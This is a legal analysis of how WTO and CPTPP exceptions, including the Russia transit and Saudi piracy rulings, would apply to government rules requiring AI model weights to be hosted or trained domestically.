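A measure that passes the necessity test can still fail under the opening words of Article XIV, which forbid a government from using it to discriminate, arbitrarily or without good reason, between "countries where like conditions prevail", or as a cover for protecting its own service suppliers. The comparison includes the government's own country, so favouring domestic firms can also count as discrimination.

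The United States argued that its betting laws did not discriminate, because they applied to everyone. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, whose text appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online across state lines. The United States replied that this civil statute could not implicitly repeal older criminal laws. The panel was not convinced, and the Appellate Body let its finding stand. Neither decided whether the act exempted American companies. The United States lost because it bore the burden of proof and had left the question in doubt.

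Antigua had also complained that prosecutors did not act against several American betting companies. The panel accepted this, but the Appellate Body found that five cases were too few to show anything without evidence about the number of suppliers and the usual pattern of enforcement. A complainant challenging an AI location rule would therefore have a much stronger case with a written exemption for domestic developers than with a few examples of lenient enforcement.

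Panels have said less about disguised restrictions. They look at a measure's design for signs that it really protects domestic firms. A minister who defended a hosting rule as security policy in Geneva and as a jobs programme at home would therefore give the complainant evidence. The jobs argument may also be unsound, since Maciel points out that locating servers in a country does not by itself create domestic value.

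### Argentina's rules on tax havens

Argentina kept a list of countries that cooperated with it on tax, and imposed heavier taxes, paperwork or checks on dealings with the rest. Panama challenged eight of these measures. Argentina defended six of them under paragraph (c), as necessary to enforce its other laws.

In 2016, the WTO's Appellate Body explained that a government relying on that paragraph must identify specific obligations in its law and show that the measure is designed to enforce them. The measure need not guarantee compliance, and the government can rely on a single law. The panel had found that the six measures met this test. It linked four of them to the taxation of earnings, one to the rules on registering branches of foreign companies and one to the law against money laundering.

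On necessity, the panel considered tax collection vitally important and found that the measures worked better together than separately. None of them was a ban, and Panama had not named a specific alternative. Panama objected that the measures also caught honest transactions. The panel answered that officials would not need the measures if they could tell honest transactions from fraudulent ones in advance, and the Appellate Body agreed.

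This argument is weak when applied to AI models. A government could say that it cannot know in advance which foreign data centre will leak a model's weights, but an auditor can examine a data centre before any weights arrive, whereas a tax evader hides the transaction.

Argentina's defence failed on the opening words of the exception, because the panel found that Argentina applied the measures in an arbitrary and unjustifiable way. According to White & Case, a country could qualify as cooperative by having an agreement to exchange tax information or merely by starting to negotiate one. After the dispute began, Argentina added Panama to the list of cooperative countries even though Panama met neither condition. A country that gave Argentina no information could therefore be on or off the list. Argentina did not appeal the panel's finding on its defence, but the Appellate Body overturned the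 finding of breach for a different reason, so Argentina did not need a defence.

Several of the measures in the case were part of the same laws that Argentina cited as consistent with the GATS. The panel treated the remaining provisions as lawful, but the Appellate Body warned that one unlawful provision can sometimes affect the legality of others. A government that wants to rely on a developer's duty to protect its weights would therefore be safer putting that duty and the location requirement in separate laws.

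### "Greater than are required" in the CPTPP

Article 14.13(3) of the CPTPP allows a server-location rule that pursues a legitimate public policy objective if the rule meets two conditions. The government must not apply it in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Its restrictions on a company's choice of servers must also not be "greater than are required" to achieve the objective.

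The CPTPP's wording is slightly more favorable to governments than the GATS in one respect, because it omits the word "necessary", which WTO rulings have interpreted as close to "indispensable". A CPTPP panel could ask only whether a lighter rule would achieve the same aim, without weighing the aim's importance against the restriction's effect on trade.

The CPTPP may be stricter than the GATS in how it treats alternatives. An alternative under the GATS must restrict trade less than the challenged measure, whereas one under Article 14.13 of the CPTPP must restrict the choice of server location less. For example, a security standard that cost each data centre $100 million to meet might keep out more foreign suppliers than a local hosting rule would. A complainant could still propose it as the less restrictive alternative under Article 14.13, because it would leave suppliers free to choose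 where to put their servers.

The discrimination condition is also broader, because it does not mention "countries where like conditions prevail". A complainant could argue that a rule discriminates between two companies, wherever they come from.

The CPTPP instructs panels to consider WTO rulings when they interpret provisions taken from WTO agreements. Article 14.13 is not one of these provisions, so WTO rulings on necessity would not bind a panel. The panel would probably still follow the WTO's approach to burden of proof and alternatives.

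### Home hosting as protection against theft

Suppose country A belongs to the CPTPP and has opened data processing to foreign suppliers under the GATS. It requires companies to serve frontier models to its users from servers in A, and says the aim is to prevent the theft of model weights. Developers in country B, who have been serving users in A from data centres in B, persuade their government to complain.

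The Appellate Body stressed in Argentina's case that a country has to justify the part of its law that caused the breach, which for A is the location requirement. If the same law also requires encryption and staff background checks, these do not help A's defence, because A could have imposed them without restricting where servers are located.

A would have a strong case that its aim is important, because a thief could run a stolen frontier model indefinitely without the developer's safeguards. But A would need evidence that foreign servers are more exposed to theft than domestic ones. In the betting case, the United States did not need evidence about Antigua in particular, because its laws distinguished between remote and other betting, not between countries. The home-hosting rule, however, treats servers in A differently from servers elsewhere.

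The rule is weakest on its contribution to preventing theft. To comply, a developer in B must copy its weights to a data centre in A, while keeping the original in B to serve everyone else. This gives thieves another site to break into and more employees to bribe. If ten countries adopted the rule, the developer would have to keep its weights in eleven countries. The rule also does not protect the weights of A's own developers, who can still keep copies abroad for foreign customers. A panel could reasonably find that the rule is incapable of preventing theft and end the analysis there.

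A could try to fix the rule by requiring that any model sold to its users be hosted only in A. Hardly any foreign developer could accept that, so the rule would close most of the market to foreign models. In a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body indicated that a measure as severe as an import ban is hard to justify unless it is likely to contribute materially to its aim. A would be excluding foreign models to protect weights that their developers could keep secure in their own countries.

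A narrower rule makes more sense. A could require its own developers to keep every copy of their weights on national territory, as the foreign-access ban does in part. There would then be fewer places from which the weights could be stolen, and A's inspectors could reach all of them. The rule would restrict trade because foreign data centres would lose A's developers as hosting customers and the developers could not send information abroad for their business.

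Domestic hosting protects against some threats much better than others. Hackers who come in over the network can attack a server in any country. Domestic hosting helps more against intruders who need physical access, and most against a foreign government that orders a data centre on its territory to hand over what it holds. A would have the strongest case if it based its defence on the risk of such orders.

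### Less restrictive ways to protect weights

B would now propose alternatives, and A would have to explain why each one falls short of its chosen level of protection.

The obvious alternative is a security standard that applies wherever the servers are. A could require every company selling a frontier model in its market to protect all copies of the weights to a set level and pass an independent audit every year. The EU already proposes annual audits for cloud providers at its higher assurance levels. A could enforce the standard without sending officials abroad, because it could suspend sales by any developer that failed. Unlike the home-hosting rule, the standard would also cover copies outside A.

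A could answer that no standard stops a host government with a court order. If A already had such a standard in force, it could also argue that the location rule adds to it. The Appellate Body accepted a similar argument in the tyre dispute, where it held that a measure already forming part of the same policy is a complement and not a substitute.

B could also point to how A treats other secrets. The Appellate Body has said that when a government uses milder measures against the same kind of wrongdoing elsewhere, that suggests a milder measure is available. If A lets its drug companies and chip designers keep their most valuable designs on foreign servers under ordinary security rules, it would need to explain why it treats model weights differently. The danger that thieves could use a stolen model for cyberattacks might justify the difference.

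Inspections agreed with the host state would meet A's concern about verification. But after the betting case, B cannot argue merely that A should have negotiated. B needs an existing agreement, or at least a firm written offer to admit A's inspectors. Private arrangements may be quicker. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. Those evaluators would check safety practices, and a government could require a similar arrangement for security without a treaty.

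Negotiations can still matter under the opening words. In a 1998 dispute over American limits on imports of shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles, the Appellate Body faulted the United States for negotiating seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. If A agreed on inspections with three allies and refused to discuss them with B, A would risk the same finding.

Technical methods for proving what a data centre is running are less mature. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the user, model and data for every job on their chips, so that auditors can check how the companies use their computing power. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, three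 times the size of a cluster that could train a model with 10^26 operations in 58 days.

That method could detect a secret training run but not the copying of a file. Another technique addresses theft more directly. Some AI chips can prove which software they have loaded before they receive the key that decrypts the weights, so the data centre's staff never see the weights unencrypted. An attacker with physical control of the chip may still find a way in, and a state that seized the building would have that control. A panel would probably accept today that neither technique protects the weights from such an attacker as well as domestic hosting does. That could change within a few years, so a government that relied on this argument would have to keep its rule under review.

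A list of approved countries is the alternative that A would find hardest to reject. A could let developers host weights in any country that meets published conditions on security and on its government's power to seize data. This would address the danger of a hostile host state while leaving developers free to use data centres in approved countries. If A is worried about only a few governments, it could exclude just those. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) describes an American rule of this kind, in force since April 2025, which bars transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to "countries of concern".

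An approved-country list would also help A under the CPTPP, because it would probably not breach Article 14.13, although A would still have to justify any limit on data transfers. Under the GATS, the danger is in how A runs the list. Argentina failed because a country could get on its list without meeting the conditions. Brazil made a similar mistake when it exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur from its tyre ban, because the exemption had nothing to do with the health risks that justified the ban. A list that admitted A's military allies regardless of their security standards would have the same fault.

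B would therefore probably win a challenge to the home-hosting rule under both treaties. A might be able to justify the narrower rule for its own developers as applied to hosting in countries whose governments could seize the weights, but it would have trouble justifying the rule for hosting elsewhere.

### A compute threshold for home training

A rule requiring domestic training must define the models it covers, and the usual threshold is 10^26 operations used in training. This threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before starting it. But if the threshold misses most of the models that worry the government, the rule contributes little to its aim.

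Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter replied that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may still have used more.

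A home-training rule with this threshold would let developers train many frontier models anywhere. It might still contribute to its aim by covering the largest models, and a measure does not have to solve the whole problem. But a panel would expect a larger contribution from a rule that closes the market for foreign training compute above the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would catch more models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that since June the company has recommended 10^25 operations as the threshold for regulating large developers. The cluster of 20,000 chips that needs 58 days to reach 10^26 operations would reach 10^25 in less than six days. A home-training rule at that level would cover many more developers and take much more business from foreign data centres. This would strengthen the government's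 case that the rule contributes to its aim, but weaken its case on trade restrictiveness.

A fixed threshold also treats developers unequally. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. An efficient domestic developer could train a stronger model and stay below the threshold, while a less efficient foreign developer could cross it with a weaker model and have to move its training. If the aim is to control dangerous models, the complainant could call that arbitrary.

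McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much compute they used. That is sensible for rules on releasing or hosting a finished model, but harder for a rule on where to train it, because nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, can forecast how strong the model will be. A government could use it to decide whether a developer must finish training at home, but by then the weights would already exist on a foreign server.

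A panel would probably accept a compute threshold as a first filter if the government had evidence for the number and revised it often. It would be less likely to accept a figure that a legislature had copied from an older law and left unchanged.

### Foreign users and foreign owners

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows how the test would apply to a foreign-access ban. A complainant could argue that the filter Anthropic trained before the government lifted the order was a less restrictive alternative, and that the government came to accept it. The United States could answer that the filter did not exist on 12 June, but that argument would justify a short emergency measure much better than a permanent ban. The order would also contribute little to its aim if, as Anthropic reported, a Chinese model could write the same exploit.

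The EU's own proposal contains a possible alternative to the trusted-provider rule. Level 2 admits foreign-controlled cloud providers that can show they can block interference from abroad. A complainant would ask why level 3 should exclude them. The Commission could reply that technical barriers may fail and that sensitive activities need a higher level of protection. That reply is stronger for a police database than for a service that a ministry could quickly replace.

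### How often exceptions succeed

Hodson (2018), in *Applying WTO and FTA Disciplines to Data Localization Measures*, considers the CPTPP a significant advance on the GATS and thinks it "strikes an appropriate balance" between the needs of business and the right to regulate. On this view, governments can choose any legitimate aim, and the agreement's conditions exclude rules that are protectionist or needlessly strict.

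Rangel and colleagues think governments can rarely meet the conditions. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, published their paper, which represents only their own views. They criticise the data-transfer exception in the USMCA, which resembles the CPTPP's, for resting on "deeply flawed WTO language". They write that governments have failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use such exceptions since the WTO began. The count comes from a paper that Rangel wrote in 2022 for Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes many trade rules.

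The figure is a reason for caution, but it exaggerates how hard it would be for a carefully designed rule to qualify for an exception. It counts the betting case as a loss for the United States, although the US laws passed the necessity test and the government could have removed the remaining objection by clarifying one statute on horse racing. Governments also rarely spend years litigating against measures that plainly qualify for an exception, so the disputes that reach a panel include a disproportionate number of weak defences. Most of these disputes concerned goods and fell under the GATT's closed list of aims. No panel has yet applied the CPTPP's version of the exception to a server-location rule.

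The two sides disagree partly about how a trade rule should apply when a government's evidence is poor. Hodson's balance depends on panels catching rules that do little for their stated aim. Rangel and colleagues worry that a government will have to prove its case to trade lawyers before it can act against a new danger. That worry is partly justified for AI, where the evidence is often secret and the technology changes faster than a dispute can be settled. It applies less to the home-hosting rule as a defence against theft, because the problem there is the rule's design, which multiplies the copies it is supposed to protect.

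Rangel and colleagues prefer Mercosur's data rules, which have no necessity test, and those in the EU's agreement with New Zealand, which have none for personal data. Both sets of rules still forbid local storage requirements and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. In the three services disputes discussed so far, about American betting laws, Argentine tax rules and European gas pipelines, the defending government met the necessity test but then failed the discrimination test, so dropping the necessity test would not have changed the results.

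## The Russia transit ruling and the GATS security exception

A government whose location rule fails under the general exceptions can still invoke the security exception in GATS Article XIV bis, which has no test of arbitrary discrimination. The betting, tax haven and pipeline defences all failed that test. Governments have argued since the 1940s about how closely others may review a claim that security requires a trade restriction. A WTO panel first ruled on this in April 2019, in a dispute over lorries and trains crossing Russia from Ukraine to Central Asia.

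### The GATT and GATS texts

Governments drafted GATT Article XXI in 1947 for trade in goods, and the GATS negotiators later adapted it for services. Both versions have three parts. Under paragraph (a), a government need not disclose information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Under paragraph (c), it may carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter, such as enforcing Security Council sanctions. Paragraph (b), the broadest, permits any action that a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", as long as the action comes under one of three headings.

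| Heading | GATT Article XXI(b) | GATS Article XIV bis(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Military supply | Trade in arms, ammunition and "implements of war", and trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment | Services supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment" |
| Nuclear materials | Fissionable materials and their raw materials | Fissionable and fusionable materials and their raw materials |
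| War and emergency | Action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | The same words |

The important difference between the GATT and GATS security exceptions is in their military headings. The GATT lets a government restrict trade in arms whoever the buyer is. The GATS has no heading for arms, so a restriction on services qualifies under its military heading only if it relates to provisioning a military establishment. Suppose a government stops an engineering firm from shipping missile parts to a private buyer abroad and from advising that buyer on missile design. The GATT heading clearly covers the parts, but the GATS heading covers the advice only if it would help to provision armed forces. Neither text specifies whose armed forces, so a government could invoke the heading for services to its own army or for services that would strengthen a foreign one.

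The words "which it considers" also matter. In 1986 the International Court of Justice heard Nicaragua's complaint against the United States under a 1956 friendship treaty. The treaty's security clause lacked those words, and the court contrasted it with GATT Article XXI before deciding for itself whether the American measures were necessary.

### Seventy years without a ruling

Czechoslovakia brought the earliest complaint involving the GATT security exception in 1949. The United States was licensing exports of military significance to Western European countries receiving Marshall Plan aid while restricting the same exports to Eastern Europe. It said it wanted to avoid adding to Eastern Europe's "military potential". Czechoslovakia replied that this was much broader than the exception's wording, which refers to supplying a "military establishment". The GATT governments rejected the complaint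 by 17 votes to 1 without interpreting the clause.

After the United States imposed an embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, it accepted a panel only on condition that the panel not examine the US reliance on Article XXI. Until 1989 a defending government could block a panel or bargain over its mandate in this way, but WTO members can no longer do so.

### Russia's limits on transit from Ukraine

Ukraine's government changed in February 2014. Russia then annexed Crimea, and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine's new leaders signed an association agreement with the EU instead of joining the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's customs union with its neighbours. Several countries imposed sanctions on Russia, and in August Russia banned many foods from the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia and Norway. In November, to stop traders from evading the ban, it also barred those foods from entering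 through Belarus on their way to other countries.

The economic part of the EU agreement took provisional effect on 1 January 2016. The same day, Russia began requiring road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to detour through Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards. In July it extended the requirement to cargo for the Kyrgyz Republic. It also banned the transit of goods on its sanctions list and goods on which the customs union charged a duty. Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic could request exemptions, but according to Ukraine, Russia had not granted any.

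Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016. It relied on GATT Article V, which guarantees freedom of transit by the most convenient international routes. It also relied on the duty to publish trade rules and on promises that Russia had made when it joined the WTO. Russia did not contest the substance of these claims. It answered that it had acted in an emergency that began in 2014, and that the panel could only record that Russia had invoked Article XXI.

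### What the other governments argued

The United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, but it agreed with Russia about the limits of the panel's role. USTR's *Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2018) called the invocation of Article XXI "self-judging and not subject to review". The United States accepted that the panel had been properly set up, but argued that no legal criteria exist for a panel to judge what a government considers essential to its security. It made the same argument for its own steel tariffs in 2018.

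Ukraine replied that a government that had broken its obligations would then decide its own case. It also asked why the drafters had listed particular circumstances if a government could invoke the exception whenever it liked.

The EU took a middle position. In its written submission, quoted in *Litigating GATT Article XXI* (2018), it accepted that each member in principle judges for itself whether a measure is necessary, but denied that members have "unfettered discretion". Like Ukraine, the EU wanted panels to interpret "essential security interests". Australia would have let the government invoking the exception determine both its interests and the measure, with the panel checking for a "sufficient nexus" between them. Brazil thought a panel should start with the listed circumstances and stop if none was present.

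Only the United States supported Russia's claim to complete immunity from review. Singapore came closest to the American view. It regarded even the existence of an emergency as "inherently subjective" and would have let the panel ask at most whether the government had acted capriciously.

### Why the panel could review the defence

The WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) begins with jurisdiction. An international tribunal can decide whether a dispute falls within its jurisdiction. The WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for security cases, and Russia had itself invoked Article XXI, so the panel had to examine that defence. The United States argued that security is a political matter, but this did not change the panel's task. The International Court of Justice has long held that it must answer a legal question even when the background is political.

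Russia's objection still depended on what "which it considers" means, and the panel saw three possible readings. On the narrowest, a government decides for itself only whether its measure is necessary. On the second, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest, which Russia needed, it also decides whether a war, an emergency or another listed circumstance exists.

The panel accepted that the grammar allows the widest reading but rejected it because of the list. The list's three headings limit a government's discretion, and they could not do so if the government could decide for itself that one of them applied. The panel added that a tribunal can establish as fact whether a war is going on, whether a measure was taken during it, and whether the measure relates to nuclear materials.

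The treaty's purpose supported this conclusion. WTO members made commitments so that traders would have security and predictability, but on Russia's reading a government could abandon any commitment whenever it wished.

The argument from the list is the strongest of these. The claim that outsiders can establish the circumstances as facts is convincing for a war but less so for an emergency short of war, because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it amounts to an emergency.

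### The American delegation in 1947

The panel then checked its reading against the drafting history. Article XXI comes from the charter of the International Trade Organization, a body that governments planned after the Second World War but never created. The first American draft, from 1946, put the security and general exceptions in one clause, and the United States proposed separating them in 1947.

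The law professor Kenneth Vandevelde found in the American delegation's papers that its members disagreed in July 1947 about the wording of the security exception. The War Department's representative wanted each government to interpret the exception for itself. Others feared that some countries would abuse that freedom, and one delegate thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to allow it. The second group won the delegation's vote. The resulting American proposal let a government judge whether its action was necessary, but not whether the action fell under one of the headings.

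Later that month, a Dutch delegate asked what an "emergency in international relations" was. He worried that his own country might claim an emergency because the peace treaties were still unsigned, and build up its agriculture in breach of the charter. The American delegate replied that the drafters were thinking particularly of the period before the end of 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but had to control its imports and exports. He said that governments needed some latitude, but should not be able to take commercial measures "under the guise of security".

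Australia asked whether a country could still bring a complaint about a security measure. The American delegate assured it that there was "no exception from the application of Article 35", the charter's rule on complaints, and the panel treated this as support for review. But he also said that other countries could not claim that a measure under the exception violated the charter, only seek redress for the harm it caused. His answer shows that complaints were possible, but it is weaker evidence of what a tribunal could decide. The vote in the American delegation is clearer evidence of what "which it considers" meant, though it shows only what one government intended by its proposal.

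The panel also surveyed what governments had said about Article XXI since 1948. It found no common understanding, so this practice could not settle the article's meaning. But it noted that governments had mostly invoked the emergency heading during armed conflicts or acute international crises, not to protect an industry.

### What counts as an emergency

The panel read "war or other emergency" as treating war as one kind of emergency. It concluded that an emergency generally means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". The situation must also give rise to defence or military interests, or to interests in maintaining law and public order. Political and economic differences are not enough, however urgent they seem to the governments concerned, because WTO members can be expected to have such disputes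 from time to time.

The second half of this definition is its main limit, because "heightened tension" alone could describe many pairs of countries in any year.

Russia was reluctant to describe its emergency. At the panel's second meeting, it asked as a "hypothetical question" whether a combination of unrest in a neighbouring country, that country's loss of control over its border, refugees and foreign sanctions would count as an emergency. The panel asked how closely this matched reality. Russia's representative pointed to a trade policy report that Ukraine had sent to the WTO in 2016, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the "military conflict in the east". Ukraine objected that WTO rules forbid the use of such reports in disputes. The panel allowed the reference because Russia was using it only to identify the situation, not to prove a breach.

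The panel then relied on other evidence that there was an emergency. The UN General Assembly had passed a resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014, and another in December 2016 that referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflicts. Several countries had imposed sanctions. The panel held that it did not matter who was responsible for the situation, so Russia could rely on the conflict even though many governments blamed Russia for it. Russia adopted all the disputed measures between November 2014 and July 2016, during the emergency.

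### Stating the interest in good faith

The remaining conditions come from the opening words of paragraph (b). The panel described essential security interests as those relating to the state's most basic functions, namely protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. The specific interests depend on a country's situation and perceptions, so each government may generally define its own.

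General international law, however, requires governments to interpret and perform treaties in good faith. A government may not escape its obligations by "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests, so it must describe the security interests it is protecting, in the panel's words, "sufficiently enough to demonstrate their veracity".

The panel requires a government to describe its threatened interests more specifically the further the situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of order. In an armed conflict on the border, these interests are obvious, and a brief description is enough. Russia had never stated its interests directly, but it had referred to the security of its border with Ukraine. The panel found this explanation "minimally satisfactory" despite its "allusiveness".

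Russia had also cited paragraph (a) as a reason not to explain itself further, and Ukraine argued that Russia could not use that paragraph to evade its burden of proof. The panel did not rule on this argument because Russia had said just enough. It remains unclear what happens if a government says nothing about its interests because the information is secret.

### Whether the measure is plausible as protection

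The good-faith requirement also applies to the link between the security interest and the measure. The panel asked only whether the restrictions were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security.

Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for choosing the EU's market over Russia's. The first of the 2016 measures began on the day the economic part of Ukraine's agreement with the EU took effect, which supported this claim. The panel accepted that the 2016 measures were an immediate response to the agreement but called this only a partial explanation, because Ukraine's choice was closely connected to the events that had led to the emergency. The 2014 measures protected a food ban that Russia had imposed in response to foreign sanctions, which were themselves a response to the emergency. All the measures restricted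 traffic from Ukraine while the border between the two countries was insecure.

The plausibility test thus allows mixed motives. *Separating the political from the economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) tries to separate the security interests behind the restrictions from the economic considerations. Under the panel's test, a government can win even if no one separates the two, provided that the economic quarrel is part of the wider conflict.

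Ukraine also produced evidence that some trade still crossed parts of the border. Under the general exceptions, this evidence might have led to an argument about whether Russia could have inspected the cargo instead. It did not affect the ruling, because the panel held that Russia alone could decide whether its measures were necessary. The panel reasoned that the words "which it considers" would have no effect unless they meant at least that.

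Ukraine and the EU had cited an earlier WTO arbitration over bananas, in which the arbitrators reviewed a party's decision under a rule that referred to what the party "considers". The panel distinguished that case because the rule also required the party to follow certain principles, and Article XXI has no such requirement.

### Why Russia won

The panel rejected the argument by Russia and the United States that it could not review the defence. Russia nevertheless won the dispute because its conflict with Ukraine was close to what the panel called the "hard core" of war. The emergency was therefore easy to prove, a vague statement of Russia's security interests was enough, and the restrictions on traffic from Ukraine were obviously connected with the conflict.

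The panel also examined Article XXI before looking for a breach, reversing the usual order of analysis. It reasoned that a panel applying the general exceptions needs to know how far a measure departs from the rules so that it can compare the measure with milder alternatives, but that the security exception requires no such comparison.

Ukraine therefore got no finding that Russia had broken its obligations. In case of an appeal, the panel recorded that Ukraine would have made a prima facie case that all the measures breached the freedom of transit, had Russia taken them in normal times. The panel did not recommend that Russia change anything, and neither side appealed.

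### A test of four questions

The ruling can be restated as four questions for any government that invokes a war or emergency. In 2020, another panel used essentially the same four under the security exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property.

1. Is there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the government take the measure during it?
3. Has the government stated its essential security interests specifically enough to show that they are genuine?
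4. Could the government plausibly have adopted the measure to protect those interests?

The panel makes its own findings on the first two questions and checks only for good faith on the last two. The defence fails if the answer to any of the four is no. If all the answers are yes, the panel does not ask whether a milder measure would have worked or whether the government treated other countries more generously. For the other two headings, a single question replaces the first two, which is whether the measure really relates to military supply or to nuclear materials.

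A Swedish measure from 1975 shows how the questions apply outside a war. Sweden limited imports of certain shoes and told its trading partners that the decline of its shoe industry threatened its emergency planning. It would have had difficulty with the first question, because it was not at war and the Cold War was a permanent background to its policy. It could have tried the military heading instead, because soldiers need boots. But a general limit on shoes mostly affects civilians, and a panel might well have found that it did not relate to supplying an army.

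Sweden would have had less trouble with the fourth question. A factory that makes shoes in peacetime can make boots in a war, so the limit could conceivably have protected its security. Sweden might still have failed the third question if the evidence showed that its real concern was jobs, because the panel objected to relabelling trade interests as security interests. The first question is the more reliable safeguard, because a complainant can win on it without proving that the government was insincere.

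### From goods to services

No panel has applied GATS Article XIV bis. The panel in the Russian case described it as an equivalent of GATT Article XXI, and most of the panel's reasoning transfers easily. The GATS repeats exactly the words "which it considers" and the clause on war or other emergency, and its list of circumstances limits the government's discretion in the same way. *Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) likewise concludes that Article XIV bis gives governments broad discretion within limits.

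The drafting history applies less well to the GATS. The American delegates of 1947 were discussing a charter for an organisation that was never created, and the GATS negotiators adopted the disputed words more than forty years later. This is unlikely to change the result, because the panel used the history only to confirm its reading of the text.

The military heading is the least settled. The panel did not need to apply it, but noted that the WTO's Appellate Body had read "relating to" in another GATT exception as requiring a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". If a later panel used the same standard, a government would have to show that its restriction on a service was closely connected with provisioning an armed force. The word "indirectly" probably extends the heading to subcontractors, such as a software firm that works for a maker of fighter aircraft. Its outer limit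 is less clear, since armies also buy ordinary services such as catering and accounting. A government still has good reason to invoke the heading, because it applies in peacetime.

Article XIV bis(2) requires governments to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services of their security measures "to the fullest extent possible", and to tell it when those measures end. A 1982 decision by the GATT governments sets a similar expectation for goods. Ukraine pointed out that Russia had not reported its transit measures under that decision, but the panel did not hold this against Russia's defence.

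Because the GATS itself contains the notification duty, a government that did not notify its measure would probably breach paragraph 2. It would probably not lose the exception, because notification is not one of the exception's conditions. A prompt notice could still help with the third question, as evidence that the government had its security interest in mind before anyone complained.

Hrynkiv and Delimatsis want WTO members to go further and agree on what "essential security interests" means and on procedures for invoking them. Such procedures would make it harder for a government to invent a security reason after a dispute begins. Agreement on a definition is further off, because WTO members normally decide by consensus and some do not accept that panels may review these claims.

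## Whether rivalry over AI is an emergency in international relations

In the transit case, Russia could point to an armed conflict on its border. A government defending an AI location rule would usually have to rely on something less serious, such as rivalry with China or the threat of cyberattacks. Panels have dealt with claims of an emergency short of war in six reports since 2019, accepting the claim in one and rejecting it in five.

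### A pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia broke off diplomatic and economic relations with Qatar, closed its borders to Qataris and ordered those already there to leave. It accused Qatar of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. That August a pirate television service, beoutQ, began showing sports to which the Qatari broadcaster beIN held the rights. During the 2018 football World Cup, Saudi municipalities promoted public screenings of beoutQ's broadcasts.

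Qatar complained against Saudi Arabia under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, whose security exception uses the same words as the GATT's. In *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), the panel found two breaches. Saudi measures against showing sympathy for Qatar had kept the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, so it could not sue those pirating its broadcasts. The Saudi authorities had also failed to prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ, although the evidence suggested that people within Saudi jurisdiction ran it.

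The panel then applied the four questions from the transit case and found that an emergency had existed since 5 June 2017. Governments seldom break off diplomatic relations, and some now maintain them even during armed conflict. Several other countries had also cut ties with Qatar. The panel took no position on whether Qatar supported terrorism, but thought the accusation itself showed how badly relations had deteriorated.

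Qatar and Japan objected that this reasoning was circular, because a government could create an emergency by cutting ties and then cite it to excuse cutting them. The panel did not have to answer, since Qatar had challenged only the treatment of beIN. Given this objection, a government that barred a rival from its AI models and chips could not safely cite the ban itself as proof of an emergency.

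Saudi Arabia described its security interest as protecting its people from terrorism and extremism, and the panel asked for no more detail. The panel accepted the defence for keeping Saudi lawyers away from beIN, which fitted a policy of ending all contact between Saudis and Qataris. But it found it implausible that Saudi Arabia had failed to prosecute beoutQ in order to protect its security, so the defence failed for that breach. Prosecution would not have required contact with Qataris, and beoutQ's piracy also hurt rights holders outside the dispute, such as UEFA and the Premier League.

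Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020 (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020), when the WTO's Appellate Body could no longer hear cases.

### American tariffs on steel and aluminium

In 2018 the Trump administration imposed extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each challenged the duties at the WTO, which published the four panel reports on 9 December 2022. The panels found that the duties broke American tariff commitments.

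The United States repeated its view that panels cannot review security measures. To the extent that it described an emergency, it pointed to global excess steelmaking capacity. The WTO (2022) report on China's complaint concludes that the evidence did not show a war or other emergency. In Norway's case, the WTO panel explained that the American evidence showed governments worried about excess capacity in one industry and cooperating to reduce it, which was not grave enough for the exception. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) notes that general concerns about military supply did not amount to an emergency either, even when combined with a wish to keep enough metal for critical infrastructure.

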